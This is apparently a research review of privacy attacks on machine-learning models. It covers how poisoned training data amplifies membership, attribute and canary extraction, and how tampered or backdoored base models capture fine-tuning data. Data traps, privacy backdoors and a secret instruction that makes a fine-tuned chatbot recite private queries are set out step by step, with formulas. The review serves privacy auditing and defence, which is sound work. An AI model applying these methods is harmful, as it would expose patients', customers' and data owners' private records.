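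Much less is known about passwords, bank details and medical information. *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII* (2026), which covers email addresses, phone numbers and Twitter handles, warns against applying its rates to official identity numbers or to financial or health data. The best evidence on such secrets comes from planted canaries, including the social security number in *The Secret Sharer*. Poisoned training data can make canaries easier to extract, and a tampered base model can capture fine-tuning data directly. The high rate for code is a good reason to remove passwords and access keys from code before training. If a model does output a long random key from its training data, the leak is easy to recognize as memorization, because the model had almost no chance of guessing the key.

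### Why reported rates differ so much

According to Rijo, in a New York copyright case between OpenAI and several news organisations, OpenAI's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found 24 that repeated the publishers' text word for word, a rate of 0.00012%. The publishers' experts got similar or lower rates from the logs. They also ran more than 250 million prompts designed to draw out the articles, some of them on models that the public could not use. These prompts produced parts of fewer than 2.6% of the works in dispute and, on average, less than 4.4% of each.

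The figures are compatible because the logs show how often ordinary users, few of whom ask for copied text, receive it, while the designed prompts show what a determined person can obtain. Even at the lower rate, a billion similar conversations would contain about 1,200 copied passages.

An average over random passages can hide the fact that a model has memorised particular books. Cooper and colleagues found that only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3 were extractable from Llama 3.1 70B, although the model had memorised nearly all of *Harry Potter*. If a model memorised one book in 200 completely and no others, the average would be 0.5%. That figure would be accurate for the collection but useless to the memorised book's author. Testing only a famous book, however, gives little information about how much of a typical book the model has memorised.

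Courts have not yet settled which measure matters. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) describes a German ruling that ChatGPT contained a copy of song lyrics and a British ruling that the image generator Stable Diffusion did not contain copies of its training images. Lemley and Cooper expect American courts to find a copy in a model only if the work is easy to extract. Lemley has represented AI companies in some of these cases, though he had no such clients as of July 2026.

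Ease of extraction is a sensible measure for private text if the tester applies it to each document and assumes a persistent attacker. Hayes and colleagues suggest basing the number of attempts on the attacker's resources or the service's limits. If a hospital's service allowed 10,000 attempts with the same opening, the chance of recovering a letter's ending would stay below 5% only if p, the chance of success on each attempt, were no more than about one in 200,000. The hospital could not use a standard greedy test to check whether its model met that limit.

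## Repeating the tests with poisoned training data

A hospital that tests its own model measures what an outsider could recover if nobody had tampered with the training data. If outsiders supplied some of that data, the real risk may be much higher than the test shows. Tramèr and colleagues used a guessing game in which the attacker can add records before training, and repeated the tests for membership, hidden attributes and canaries on poisoned models. Adding a small number of well-chosen records made the attacks ten to a hundred times as effective, and the records that had been safest lost the most protection.

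### Making the target influential

The attacker needs the target record's presence to change the model's output as much as possible. Adding correct copies of the record does not help, because the model then memorises it whether or not the hospital's own data contained it. With a nearest-neighbour classifier, planted records can make the target break a tied vote, so one query reveals membership with certainty. For a vote among k neighbours, the attacker plants k − 1 copies of the target, half of them mislabelled, and one mislabelled near-copy.

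Without poisoning, some records are impossible to detect. If a patient labelled "ill" lies in the middle of a dense cluster of patients with the same label, removing that patient does not change the classifier's answer to any query. The poisoning attack works on these patients too, so it creates a leak where none existed. Tramèr and colleagues prove a similar result for linear support vector machines, which separate two classes with a boundary that depends only on the records closest to it. A planted record can make the target one of these closest records, but only if the target lies on the outer edge of its class.

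### Mislabelled copies

Neural networks train with some randomness, so no record can act as a perfect tie-breaker. Outliers come closest, because a model cannot predict them from the rest of its data. The attacker cannot alter the target but can turn it into an outlier by adding copies with a wrong label. If the target is a photograph of a ship and the copies are labeled "truck", the model learns to classify that photograph as a truck. If the training data also includes the original with its correct label, it counteracts the copies and raises the model's confidence in "ship".

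For one photograph of a ship, models that had trained on it gave the right answer a probability of 99.99% to 100%, and models that had not gave it 99.98% to 100%, too close to tell the two groups apart reliably. With 16 mislabelled copies of the photograph in the training data, the range was 0.4% to 28.5% for models that had trained on the original and 0% to 2.4% for those that had not, so any probability above 2.4% meant the model had trained on it.

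To measure the effect more widely, Tramèr and colleagues picked 250 CIFAR-10 images at random and added up to 16 copies of each, giving all copies of an image the same wrong label. They trained 128 models, each on the poisons and a random half of the 50,000 original images, then attacked each model with LiRA, using the others as reference models. Eight copies per target raised the true-positive rate from 7% to 59% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If one in 100 tested images were a member, a positive result would be right about 86% of the time instead of 41%. When the attack was set to find half of the members, poisoning reduced the share of non-members misidentified as members from 24% to 0.05%. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the true-positive rate rose from 22% to 69%.

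Almost all of the gain came from records that were previously hard to attack. Among the 5% of images most exposed without poisoning, LiRA already found 73% of members, and poisoning added little. Among the least exposed 5%, four mislabelled copies raised the share of members found from 0.1%, no better than guessing, to 43%. An attacker who targets a patient before training can therefore make a typical X-ray about as easy to find as an unusual one.

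Poisoning also nearly removes the need for reference models. LiRA uses them because confidence varies widely between images, but adding 16 mislabelled copies of each target pushes every target's confidence into a similar low range, so one threshold works for all of them. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a single threshold identified 0.1% of members without poisoning and 43% with it. For a large model, adding a few records may be far cheaper than training even one reference model.

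The choice of wrong label hardly matters as long as every copy has the same one. When Tramèr and colleagues gave four copies four different wrong labels, the attack did worse at low false-positive rates than with no poisoning. The model then spread its predictions almost evenly over the classes, and the genuine image made little difference.

### What the attacker must know and hide

Anyone running a membership test needs the record in question, but a poisoner needs it before training begins. Tramèr and colleagues tested how closely the attacker's copy must match the record by supplying a similar image instead, often of the same object from another angle. With four poisons per target, the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1% fell by a factor of less than 1.6. An attacker with a different photograph of the same person might therefore still succeed, though the experiment did not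 use faces.

A more serious objection is that the poisons are conspicuous. Eight identical images with the same wrong label should be easy to catch by removing duplicates or checking labels. Tramèr and colleagues put no limit on how the poisons looked because they wanted to measure the worst case. Disguising the copies by adding noise, or by rotating and shifting them, weakened the attack. The model's performance, however, gave little sign of the poisoning. Test accuracy fell from 92% to 88% when all 250 attacks ran at once, using up to 4,000 mislabelled images. A real attacker might have only one target and so need fewer poisons.

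Chen, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Amplifying Membership Exposure via Data Poisoning*, tried to make poisoned data that would pass inspection. They targeted a whole class, such as aeroplanes, so the attacker needed only similar pictures, not the victims' own. In the simple version, the attacker adds pictures of aeroplanes with wrong labels, while in the stealthy version every label is correct.

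The stealthy version works on models that combine a ready-made feature extractor, which turns a picture into a list of numbers, with a small new classifier. The attacker takes a correctly labelled picture of a dog and changes its pixels very slightly, by at most 16 steps on a scale of 255, until the extractor's output resembles its output for an aeroplane. People still see a dog. The classifier receives something that looks like an aeroplane with the label "dog", and has to learn finer details of the real aeroplanes to tell them apart. Formally, the attacker looks for the altered picture x′ that minimises

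distance between g(x′) and g(aeroplane), with every pixel of x′ within 16/255 of the original

where g is the feature extractor.

The table shows results for one network, ResNet50, under a simple threshold test. The CIFAR-10 models were trained on 10,000 clean images and 1,000 poisoned ones. The tissue models, which look for signs that cancer has spread, were trained on 10,000 clean images and 5,000 poisoned ones.

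| Setting | AUC: clean, mislabelled, correctly labelled | Members found at a 1% false-positive rate, in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, extractor fixed | 0.60, 0.93, 0.86 | 1.1%, 7.4%, 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10, extractor fine-tuned | 0.58, 0.94, 0.59 | 1.3%, 13.4%, 1.3% |
| Tissue images, extractor fixed | 0.54, 0.70, 0.61 | 1.4%, 2.3%, 1.5% |

The correctly labelled poisons raised the AUC substantially on CIFAR-10 but did little to help an attacker identify training examples with confidence. Across all five datasets and five networks, the average true-positive rate never exceeded 4% at a false-positive rate of 1%. The effect also vanished when the model's owner fine-tuned the extractor, because the tiny pixel changes no longer worked as intended. Chen and colleagues report that poisoning also helps a stronger, LiRA-style attack, so the simple test may understate the danger. Even so,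 their results suggest that an attacker who has to hide the poisons loses most of the advantage.

Mislabelled poisons were much less effective when they came from a different image collection. An ordinary penalty on large weights during training also held the AUC to about 0.52 for ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 with either kind of poison, though accuracy was about 80% instead of 85%.

### Services that return only a label

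A bank may tell applicants only whether they have a loan, without giving a probability. Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues (2023) found in *Chameleon* that earlier tests for this label-only setting identify almost no members at low false-positive rates. Adding a fixed number of mislabelled copies, as Tramèr and colleagues do, lowered the share of members found to zero at a false-positive rate of 1%.

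The ship example shows why. With 16 mislabelled copies, the model's confidence that the photograph showed a ship was at most 28.5% even when the genuine photograph was in the training data, so it would probably have answered "truck" either way. An attacker who sees only labels cannot then tell whether the photograph was present, although one who sees the probabilities still can. The label-only attacker needs just enough poison for the model to get the answer wrong without the target and right with it. That amount differs between records, so Chameleon adjusts it for each one.

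1. Train eight reference models without the target and average their confidence in its true label.
2. If the average is above 15%, add one mislabelled copy and train again. Stop once it falls to 15%, or after a set number of rounds.
3. Make many slightly altered versions of the image and keep 64 on which the reference models behave much as they do on the original.
4. Query the target model with these versions. A low share of wrong answers suggests membership.

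The attacker can choose the amount of poison using only reference models that were not trained on the target, because confidence falls faster in those models than in models that were. The table compares Chameleon with the best earlier test, which estimates how much an image has to change before the model labels it differently.

| Dataset | Earlier test, 0.1% false positives | Chameleon, 0.1% | Earlier test, 1% | Chameleon, 1% | Poisons per target |
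|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road signs (GTSRB) | 0.04% | 3.1% | 1.1% | 11.4% | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.08% | 8.3% | 1.3% | 22.8% | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.02% | 29.6% | 3.6% | 52.5% | 0.6 |

On a dataset of shopping records, Chameleon found 45.8% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. The poisons lowered test accuracy on the image datasets by less than two percentage points. Many targets in CIFAR-100 needed no poison, presumably because models often misclassify its images unless trained on them.

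On CIFAR-10, the adaptive method, which adjusts the amount of poison, found 22.9% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 8.1% for the best fixed number of copies, although both had an AUC of 0.76. Hiding the probabilities is therefore weak protection against someone who can add training data. Differential privacy with an epsilon of 4 stopped the attack completely in this experiment, but it cut the model's accuracy from 84% to 49%.

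### Hidden attributes

Tramèr and colleagues infer a hidden field by poisoning both possible versions of a person's record. Suppose the attacker knows everything about someone in a census dataset except their gender, and the model predicts income. The attacker adds copies of the record, some with "female" and some with "male", all with the wrong income. Both versions then have a high loss. The genuine record, which has the right income, lowers the loss on the version that matches it.

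The attack measures the difference between the two losses and compares it with the differences in reference models, much as LiRA does for membership. With 16 poisons per person, it picked out 30% of women while mislabelling 0.1% of men as women. Mehnaz and colleagues' attack, which uses no poisoning, picked out 1%. To find half of the women, the older attack mislabelled 39% of men and the new one 1.2%.

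Part of this gain may come from the reference models, which the older attack does not use. The comparison with imputation is more informative. Tramèr and colleagues trained their imputation baseline on the whole dataset except the 500 targets, and it beat the unpoisoned attack. Their poisoning attack beat the baseline only with four or more poisons per person. The clean model seems to have revealed nothing about these people's gender beyond what general statistics showed, but the poisoned model revealed something specific to them.

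The result for marital status was weaker. Poisoning raised the true-positive rate from 4% to 18% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which helped to identify a few people with confidence. At false-positive rates above 5%, every version of the attack did worse than imputation, so poisoning was no use for guessing everyone's status.

### Properties of the whole dataset

Poisoning can also expose facts about a training set as a whole. *Property Inference From Poisoning* (Mahloujifar, Ghosh and Chase, 2021) studies an attacker who contributes a fixed share of the training records, sees only the model's top answers, and wants to know how common some property is among the records.

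A made-up example shows how the extra records can help an attacker. A hospital has 10,000 records, and the attacker wants to know whether 5% or 10% of the patients have HIV. Suppose that none of the patients with HIV returned to hospital. The attacker adds 750 invented records of HIV patients, all labelled "returned".

| Real HIV patients | Invented HIV patients | Share labelled "returned" | Likely answer for an HIV patient |
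|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (5%) | 750 | 60% | Returned |
| 1,000 (10%) | 750 | 43% | Did not return |

The model's answer for a typical HIV patient then shows which figure is right. As with the nearest-neighbour classifier, the attacker sets up a near tie so that the unknown fact determines the answer.

*SNAP* (2022) turned the idea into an attack that compares the model's confidence scores. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time with low rates of poisoning on four datasets, and ran 56.5 times as fast as the best earlier attack. It can also estimate the exact proportion of records with a property, or detect whether any record has it. If the property is rare enough, detecting it is close to a membership test. *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021), a survey, warns that encryption, special hardware and differential privacy may all fail to hide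 such properties.

### Canaries in language models

Text has no labels to falsify, so Tramèr and colleagues adapted the attack for language models. They trained small versions of GPT-2 on about three million tokens of Wikipedia text containing canaries. Each canary was a 125-token opening followed by a random six-digit number. The attacker knew the opening and ranked all one million possible numbers by the model's loss.

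Ranking by loss alone worked badly, with an average exposure of 3.1 bits, because language models assign some numbers a high probability in any context. A number such as 123456 ranks high even if it never followed that opening. Comparing the target model's loss with that of reference models corrects for this, because only the target model assigns the true number a higher probability than usual. Using two reference models raised the exposure to 7.1 bits, and using more raised it to 7.4.

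The tests used two forms of poisoning. In the first, the attacker repeats the known opening many times, each time followed by zeros, so that the model becomes confident in the zeros and the genuine number stands out as an exception. With 64 repetitions, about 0.3% of the dataset, exposure rose from 7.4 to 9.2 bits. In the second, the attacker also chooses the text before the secret, for example by designing a form that people fill in or by messaging the victim just before they write the secret. Canaries leaked more after text that was hard for the model to predict, such as computer code or random tokens.

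The next table separates the effects of reference models and poisoning. The last column converts the average exposure into a rank among the million numbers.

| Attacker's resources | Exposure (bits) | Equivalent rank |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3.1 | about 117,000 |
| Reference models | 7.4 | about 5,900 |
| Poisoning | 7.3 | about 6,300 |
| Both | 11.4 | about 370 |

Poisoning and reference models each helped about equally on their own, and their gains added up almost exactly when combined. Tramèr and colleagues' main result is that poisoning cut the median number of guesses from 9,018 to 230. The 9,018 figure is too low for an attacker with neither resource, so it appears to include reference models already. If so, the 39-fold improvement is due to poisoning alone. With a limit of 100 guesses, an attacker recovered 0.1% of canaries with neither resource, 10% with reference models and 42%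 with both.

Poisoning increased exposure as long as the attacker knew at least the last eight tokens, or about six words, of the text before the secret. An attacker who knows that a form always has the same words before the card number would meet that condition.

### Teaching a model to memorise secrets

*Teach LLMs to Phish* (Panda, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack, "neural phishing", that no longer requires the attacker to know the victim's text. The attacker adds a few dozen ordinary-looking sentences to the training data, each ending in an invented card number or similar detail. These sentences teach the model to memorise numbers in that kind of context. When the company later fine-tunes the model on its own documents, the model memorises a real number that appears there only once or twice.

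In the main experiments, the researchers used Pythia 2.8B and the Enron emails, with a 12-digit secret that appeared twice. They trained at least 100 models for each setting and counted a success only if the model produced all 12 digits. Without poisoning, they never recovered a secret.

| Poisons | Full secret recovered |
|---|---|
| 50 unrelated sentences | 10% |
| The same kind, reworded so that the model did not fix on the invented digits | 15% |
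| Biographies of Alexander Hamilton, for a secret in a user's biography | about 40% |
| The victim's exact text with an invented number (25 poisons) | about 67% |

Even a vague idea of the text before a secret therefore helped the attacker a great deal. An attacker who expects the secret to follow someone's biography can use anyone's biography as poison. The poisons that most resembled the victim's text worked no better than the others unless they matched it exactly. Changing details such as the name and job in the query raised the success rate further, to as much as 80%, so the attacker doesn't need the victim's exact text for the query either. Removing duplicates from the training data doesn't prevent the attack, because every poison can be different.

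A second copy of the secret raised the success rate by about 20 percentage points on average. Larger models were more vulnerable over the range tested, from 1.4 to 6.9 billion weights. Failed attempts often still got the first six to nine digits right, and a card number's check digit helps an attacker recognise a correct guess.

The attack's main weakness is timing. The model has to train on the poisons before the secret, and its memorization of the secret fades if training continues. The success rate was still high after 400 further training steps on clean text but fell to zero after 1,000. The attack would therefore work best on a short fine-tuning run, or one in which the secret comes near the end.

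The effect of the poisons lasted longer than the model's memorization of the secret. Panda and colleagues inserted 50 poisons into a base model a third of the way through its original training, then trained it for 10,000 steps on clean text before showing it the secret. They still recovered the secret about 30% of the time. When they inserted the poisons at the end of the base model's training, the rate was nearly 10%. Someone who posts poisoned text online could therefore affect companies that fine-tune the resulting base model much later, even without access to those companies' data.

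### How well the attacks carry over to newer models

There is little evidence on newer models. None of the studies in this section attacked a current commercial model, and the largest model they tested has 13 billion weights.

Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Landscape Poisoning*, come closest to a follow-up. For each of 100 secrets, such as a social security number, they add 100 texts with the same opening but different invented numbers. Before each added text they place a short string of tokens, chosen using a similar model, that makes ordinary training lower the probability of the invented number. The true number is then the only likely one among many unlikely invented ones.

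After 20 passes over the data, the poisoned GPT-2 Small assigned a probability above one half to 57% of the secrets, and the poisoned Llama 2 13B did so for 98%. An attacker would expect to recover each of these secrets within two attempts. No secret reached that level in the clean version of either model. The number of poisoned texts matters, since in a test on one secret, 50 had little effect and 500 worked less well than 100.

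The rate for Llama 2 13B is higher than Panda and colleagues' best rate of 80%, while the rate for GPT-2 Small is lower. The conditions are easier for the attacker, who knows the wording before the secret when preparing the poisons. Twenty passes over the data are also far more than the single pass often used to train large models. Al Mamun and colleagues argue that a second attack, which ranks candidate numbers by how sharply the loss rises around them, defeats differential privacy. But it ranked the secret first only when the added noise was so small that epsilon was infinite, meaning the training gave no privacy guarantee.

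In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) use poisoning to help data owners detect whether a model was trained on their data. They trained language models from scratch on text in which fewer than 0.005% of the tokens were poisoned. The models learned a secret response to a secret prompt, although neither appeared in the training data. The owner can later give a suspect model the prompt and check for the response. In their tests, the probability of getting such a result by chance was below 10⁻⁵⁵. This gives a publisher who prepares in advance much stronger evidence than any ordinary membership test does.

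### When a partner supplies the data

All of these attacks require an attacker who can both add training data and query the finished model. This assumption may be too strong for a hospital that trains on its own records and keeps the model in-house, unless the attacker is an employee. But when organisations pool their data, every partner can do both.

Tramèr and colleagues tested a case in which an honest party and a malicious party each supply half of the training data. The malicious party wants to expose all of the honest party's records but does not know what they are. It takes ordinary CIFAR-10 images and gives every one the same label, say "truck", which turns the honest party's ships and dogs into outliers. With 12,500 images from each side, the attack's true-positive rate across the honest party's data rose from 9% to 16% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. At the threshold that found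 half of the honest party's records, the false-positive rate fell from 24% to 3%.

This gain is modest for an attacker who controls half the data, compared with what eight copies achieved against a single image. But it affects everyone in the data, including people the attacker has never heard of. For the 5% of records that were safest before the poisoning, the true-positive rate rose from 0.1% to 3.7%.

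A smaller share may be enough in federated learning, where each participant trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the weight changes to a central server. Al Mamun and colleagues let one of ten participants control only its own training. Depending on the model, 83% to 100% of the other participants' secrets then had a probability above one half, compared with at most 7% without the attack. The attacker knew the format of the secrets but had never seen them.

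### Limiting the influence of outliers

The attacks turn records into outliers, so limiting an outlier's effect on training should weaken the attacks. Tramèr and colleagues tried loss clipping, which caps the loss each example can contribute. With a cap of 1, an example with a loss of 5 counts only a fifth as much as it otherwise would. This cap affects examples for which the model's confidence in the correct answer is below about 37%.

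The targeted attack depends on such examples. When several mislabelled copies outweigh the genuine ship image, its loss becomes very large, which pulls the model's confidence back up. With the cap, the genuine image can no longer offset the copies, so its presence makes little difference. One mislabelled copy still helped the attacker slightly, but further copies made the attack less successful at low false-positive rates.

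The same cap had no effect on the untargeted attack. Tramèr and colleagues do not explain why, but a likely reason is that this attack does not insert several exact but mislabeled copies of any clean record. The record's loss therefore rises less, and the cap limits its influence less. A stricter cap badly damaged the accuracy of a model with half its data poisoned.

Clipping is also a poor general defence. A cap of 1 left the membership test without poisoning almost as strong as before. A cap of 0.001 reduced that test nearly to guessing but lowered the model's accuracy from 91% to 87%, and poisoning could still triple the test's success at low false-positive rates. Differential privacy limits each record's influence whatever the rest of the dataset contains, so its guarantee holds even when some of the data is poisoned.

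### Joint training under encryption

Hospitals and banks that cannot show each other their records can still train a model together using secure multiparty computation. These cryptographic methods let several parties compute a result from their combined data while guaranteeing that nobody learns more about the others' data than the result reveals.

That is reassuring for a simple calculation. In the classic example, two millionaires find out which of them is richer and learn nothing else about each other's wealth, so the result reveals a single bit. When the result is a neural network, it is hard to say how much it reveals, and a partner can increase that amount by choosing what data to contribute, without breaking the encryption or departing from the protocol. Encryption may even help the partner, since it prevents the other hospitals from inspecting the records for mislabelled copies.

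A hospital in such a project therefore needs both encryption and joint training that limits each record's influence. It also needs to run its privacy tests on poisoned data. Tramèr and colleagues warn that audits using ordinary canaries may underestimate the leak, because even a small poisoning attack can expose an average record almost as much as an outlier. In a trial run, a hospital could add mislabeled copies of a few of its own typical records, train the model with and without the originals, and measure how easily an attacker could tell the two versions apart.

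## Checking a downloaded model for tampering that captures private data

A hospital that keeps its training data private can still expose it by fine-tuning a base model that someone has tampered with. Suppose the hospital downloads a language model from a public site, fine-tunes it on clinical letters, and offers the result to other hospitals. The base model's publisher could have set its weights so that fine-tuning leaves copies of the letters in the model or makes it memorise them more strongly. The publisher could then recover letters by querying or downloading the finished model, without ever having access to the hospital's data or training run.

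Anyone can upload a model to the large sharing sites. *PreCurious* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) describes how a user who wants a well-known model might get a tampered copy instead. The user might mistype the model's name, install a package with the right name but a false, higher version number, or download from a site that an attacker has broken into.

### How a data trap works

Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, built base models that store whole training records in their weights. Their "data trap" is a single unit of the network. It multiplies each number in the input x by a weight, adds a constant b called the bias, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise:

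h = max(0, w·x + b)

Fine-tuning adjusts w and b in proportion to their gradients, the rates at which the loss changes with each of them. Let g be the rate at which the loss changes with the unit's output h. For a record x̂ that makes the output positive,

gradient for the weights = g × x̂

gradient for the bias = g

Dividing the first by the second gives x̂, the record itself. Records that leave the output at zero add nothing to either gradient, so the division is exact if only one record in the batch activates the unit.

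The attacker sees only the finished model, not the gradients. But each update subtracts the gradients, multiplied by a step size η, from the weights and the bias, and the attacker knows the starting values. So

x̂ = (change in w) / (change in b)

Suppose a picture has three pixels with brightnesses 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, the step size is 0.05, and g is 100. The weights then fall by 1, 4.5 and 2.5, and the bias falls by 5. Dividing each weight's drop by 5 gives back the brightness of each pixel.

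This works only if no later record changes the same weights. After the update, the unit's sum for any new record x is

w·x + b − ηg(x̂·x + 1)

Brightnesses lie between 0 and 1, so x̂·x cannot be negative, and the sum falls by at least ηg, which is 5 in the example. If the original sum cannot exceed 5 for any record, the unit now outputs zero for every record. Its gradients are also zero, so the captured picture stays in the weights until training ends.

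For the trap to shut, g must be large and positive. The attacker makes it large by connecting the trap to the model's output through a large weight. When the trap opens, its signal swamps the rest of the model and pushes the prediction towards an arbitrary class. With C classes, that class is wrong with a probability of about 1 − 1/C. Training then pushes the trap's output down, which means that g is positive and the trap shuts. If the class happens to be right, g is negative, and the trap stays open and usually ends up with an unreadable mixture of records. With 64 traps and ten classes, the expected number of captured records is

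64 × (1 − 1/10) = 57.6, or about 58

This is a best case because it assumes that each trap opens for exactly one record in a batch. A trap captures nothing if it opens too rarely, and a blend of several records if it opens too easily. Feng and Tramèr used 10,000 photographs in batches of 64 and set each trap to open for about ten of the photographs. At that setting, the first batch to open a trap would contain more than one of those ten photographs only about 3% of the time.

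### What the traps recovered

Feng and Tramèr fine-tuned a small network on CIFAR-10, and most of the pictures they recovered look identical to the originals. Some traps failed to shut and a few blended two pictures, as the theory predicts. When the attacker also supplied the network's final layer, every trap shut. Someone who publishes a ready-made medical classifier for others to fine-tune would also supply that layer.

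Transformers, the design behind most current language models, are harder to rig. They process a sentence as separate tokens, so simple traps would collect single words from many sentences. Feng and Tramèr therefore made each trap respond to a particular position in the sentence and to an average of the whole sentence. The traps for one sentence then activate together, and each stores one word.

They tested this on BERT, an older language model, fine-tuned to sort questions by topic. Of the 16 questions they list from one run, most match a training question almost word for word, sometimes with stray words at the end, and one mixes four questions together. They also recovered recognisable grey pictures from an image transformer.

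The traps reduce the model's capacity for its normal task. The image transformer lost four of its 12 layers and 320 of its 768 internal features to them, and its accuracy on new images was 83%, compared with 95% for the original. A user who tried both would notice the difference. Feng and Tramèr suggest that an attacker could hide the loss by starting from a larger model, but they did not test this. They also report only the runs in which the traps did not wreck the model.

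The attacker must be able to read the finished weights, and the user must retrain the whole model with plain gradient descent. Many users instead train with Adam, which rescales the update to each weight separately, and the simple division would probably fail for them. Feng and Tramèr did not test methods that train only a small part of the model.

### Perfect membership inference, and the limits of differential privacy

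An attacker who already has a target record can test whether it was in the fine-tuning data without seeing the fine-tuned weights. Feng and Tramèr set up a unit that responds only to that record, so the unit's outgoing weights change only if the record is in the data. The attacker queries the model with the record before and after fine-tuning. A large change in the scores shows with certainty that the record was included, whereas ordinary membership tests are far less certain.

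Querying can also recover the data held in a trap, at least in a small network. Feng and Tramèr reconstructed a CIFAR-10 image with fewer than 10,000 queries by finding, for each pixel, the value at which the trap opens. They had to feed the network arbitrary numbers, which a text-only service would not allow.

The single-record trap also brings differentially private training close to the worst case its guarantee covers. The standard method caps each record's gradient and adds random noise at every step. The proof behind its epsilon (the strength of the guarantee, where smaller is stronger) allows for a worst case in which one weight moves only if the target record is present and the attacker watches every step. Many practitioners consider this too pessimistic and accept an epsilon of 8 or more. The trap creates such a weight, and an attacker who sees only the finished model does nearly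 as well as one who watches every step.

Suppose the cap is 1, the noise at each step has a spread of σ, and the target appears in j of the T batches. Ignoring the step size, the total change in the trap's weight is

with the target: j + noise of spread σ√T

without the target: noise of spread σ√T

Feng and Tramèr used these two distributions to calculate the smallest epsilon consistent with the attacker's success. This was between 64% and 73% of the promised epsilon when the promised epsilon ranged from 1 to 8. They derived the figures from the formula instead of running the attack many times, and they fine-tuned only the last layers of a small image model.

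An attack close to the theoretical limit can still be weak. In the run with an epsilon of 3, σ was 1, and each record took part in about 27 of the roughly 2,700 training steps. The target's presence shifted the total by 27, against noise with a standard deviation of 52. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, that would identify about 0.5% of members, compared with about 3% in the run with an epsilon of 8. A few results would be much more damaging. At an epsilon of 8, the most revealing ones multiply the odds of membership by about 300. Differential privacy therefore weakens an attack that otherwise never fails, but a user with an untrusted base model should not count on being much safer than the epsilon guarantee.

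### Base models that strengthen ordinary tests

Other attacks leave the network's structure alone and make standard membership tests work better. Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, a separate paper with the same main title, start with a list of target records and train the base model a little further before releasing it. For image models, they minimise

α × (average loss on ordinary data) − (1 − α) × (average loss on the targets)

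where α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. The minus sign pushes up the loss on the targets. Fine-tuning then sharply lowers the loss on any target in the user's data, while the other targets keep a high loss. It proved difficult to raise the loss of language models far enough, so for these Wen and colleagues changed the minus to a plus. The base model then memorises all the targets in advance. Fine-tuning reinforces the ones in the user's data, and the model gradually forgets the rest.

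| Base model and targets | Members found at a 1% false-positive rate, original base model | Same, tampered base model |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, CIFAR-10 images | 2.6% | 13.1% |
| CLIP, ImageNet images | 18.8% | 50.3% |
| GPT-Neo 125M, personal details | 4.9% | 87.4% |
| ClinicalBERT, invented diagnoses | 2.4% | 93.3% |

The tampering lowered the accuracy of the fine-tuned image models by less than one percentage point, so a user would be unlikely to notice. Each personal detail appeared ten times in the fine-tuning text, and a detail that appears once would probably leak less. The attack also exposed people whom Wen and colleagues had not targeted. Of the similar personal details about them that were in the fine-tuning text, the test still found 66%.

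The fine-tuning method greatly affects how many of the targeted members the test finds. With LoRA, which freezes the base model and trains a small set of added weights, the test found 33% of them instead of 87%. When the frozen model was also compressed to 4 bits per weight, the test found 5%. The model's loss on ordinary text rose slightly in both cases.

The attack in *PreCurious* needs no list of targets, only data similar to the user's. Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on such data before releasing the model. Because the model has already learned the general style of, say, medical abstracts, the user's fine-tuning leads it to memorise more of the individual ones. This approach suits attacks on users who train for a fixed number of passes. If the user instead stops once the model is good enough, the attacker weakens the base model so that reaching the same quality takes more passes. A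 tutorial published with the model can steer users towards the settings the attacker expects.

When users trained only small added modules, tampering raised the share of training records identified at a 1% false-positive rate from 9% to 16% for Enron emails, from 11% to 92% for medical texts, and from 17% to 97% for financial news. Liu and colleagues emphasise the 8-fold, 131-fold and 36-fold gains at a false-positive rate of 0.01%. Those gains are less reliable because, judging by the steps between the reported percentages, the test sets held roughly 350 to 2,100 records, too few to measure so low a rate.

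The tampering mainly helps the publisher, who can use the tampered base model as a reference. In a test with lighter tampering and no reference model, the AUC for Enron emails rose only from 0.550 to 0.553.

Liu and colleagues also report extracting three email addresses from a model trained with an epsilon of 0.05, using a published copy of the data with the addresses removed. At that epsilon, one record can raise the chance of almost any result by only about 5%, so the private record can have contributed very little unless the same address appeared in many records. The attacker may have worked out the addresses largely from the published text around them. That would be a good reason to be careful with "anonymised" releases, but it wouldn't show that differential privacy failed.

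### A base model that recites its users' queries

In the most practical of these attacks, described by Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) in *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs*, the attacker can send messages to the finished chatbot and read its replies, but cannot see its weights or probabilities. The attacker tries to recover the queries in the fine-tuning data. A company may have spent years collecting these queries from customers or experts, and anyone who has them can get another model to write the answers.

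1. Before releasing the base model, the publisher trains it to respond to a secret instruction by reciting a query from its training data that begins with a given word. The publisher also trains it to refuse if no query begins with that word.
2. A developer fine-tunes the model on private queries and answers, and puts it online.
3. The publisher sends the secret instruction with common opening words, many times for each word.
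4. The publisher drops the words that mostly produce refusals or replies that never repeat, and keeps the other replies as probable queries.

The base model learns a general link between the secret instruction and whatever queries it has trained on. It cannot contain the developer's private queries, because the publisher has never seen them. But the link survives fine-tuning, and the model then recites the developer's queries instead of the publisher's.

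Zhang and colleagues tested four base models with between 3 and 32 billion weights. They fine-tuned each one on 5,000 general queries from a dataset called Dolly and, separately, on 5,000 queries from a finance dataset. At most 0.3% of these queries had also appeared in the publisher's training data. They scored each reply against the closest real query:

overlap = 2 × length of the shared opening / (length of the reply + length of the real query)

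An exact copy scores 100%. A 12-token reply that shares its first five tokens with an eight-token query scores 10/20, or 50%. The table gives the results for Dolly when the attacker used opening words that occurred in the data.

| Base model | Average overlap, untampered | Average overlap, tampered | Best of ten replies, untampered | Best of ten replies, tampered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.6% | 25.3% | 23.5% | 49.4% |
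| Qwen2.5 7B | 13.4% | 29.8% | 27.4% | 63.5% |
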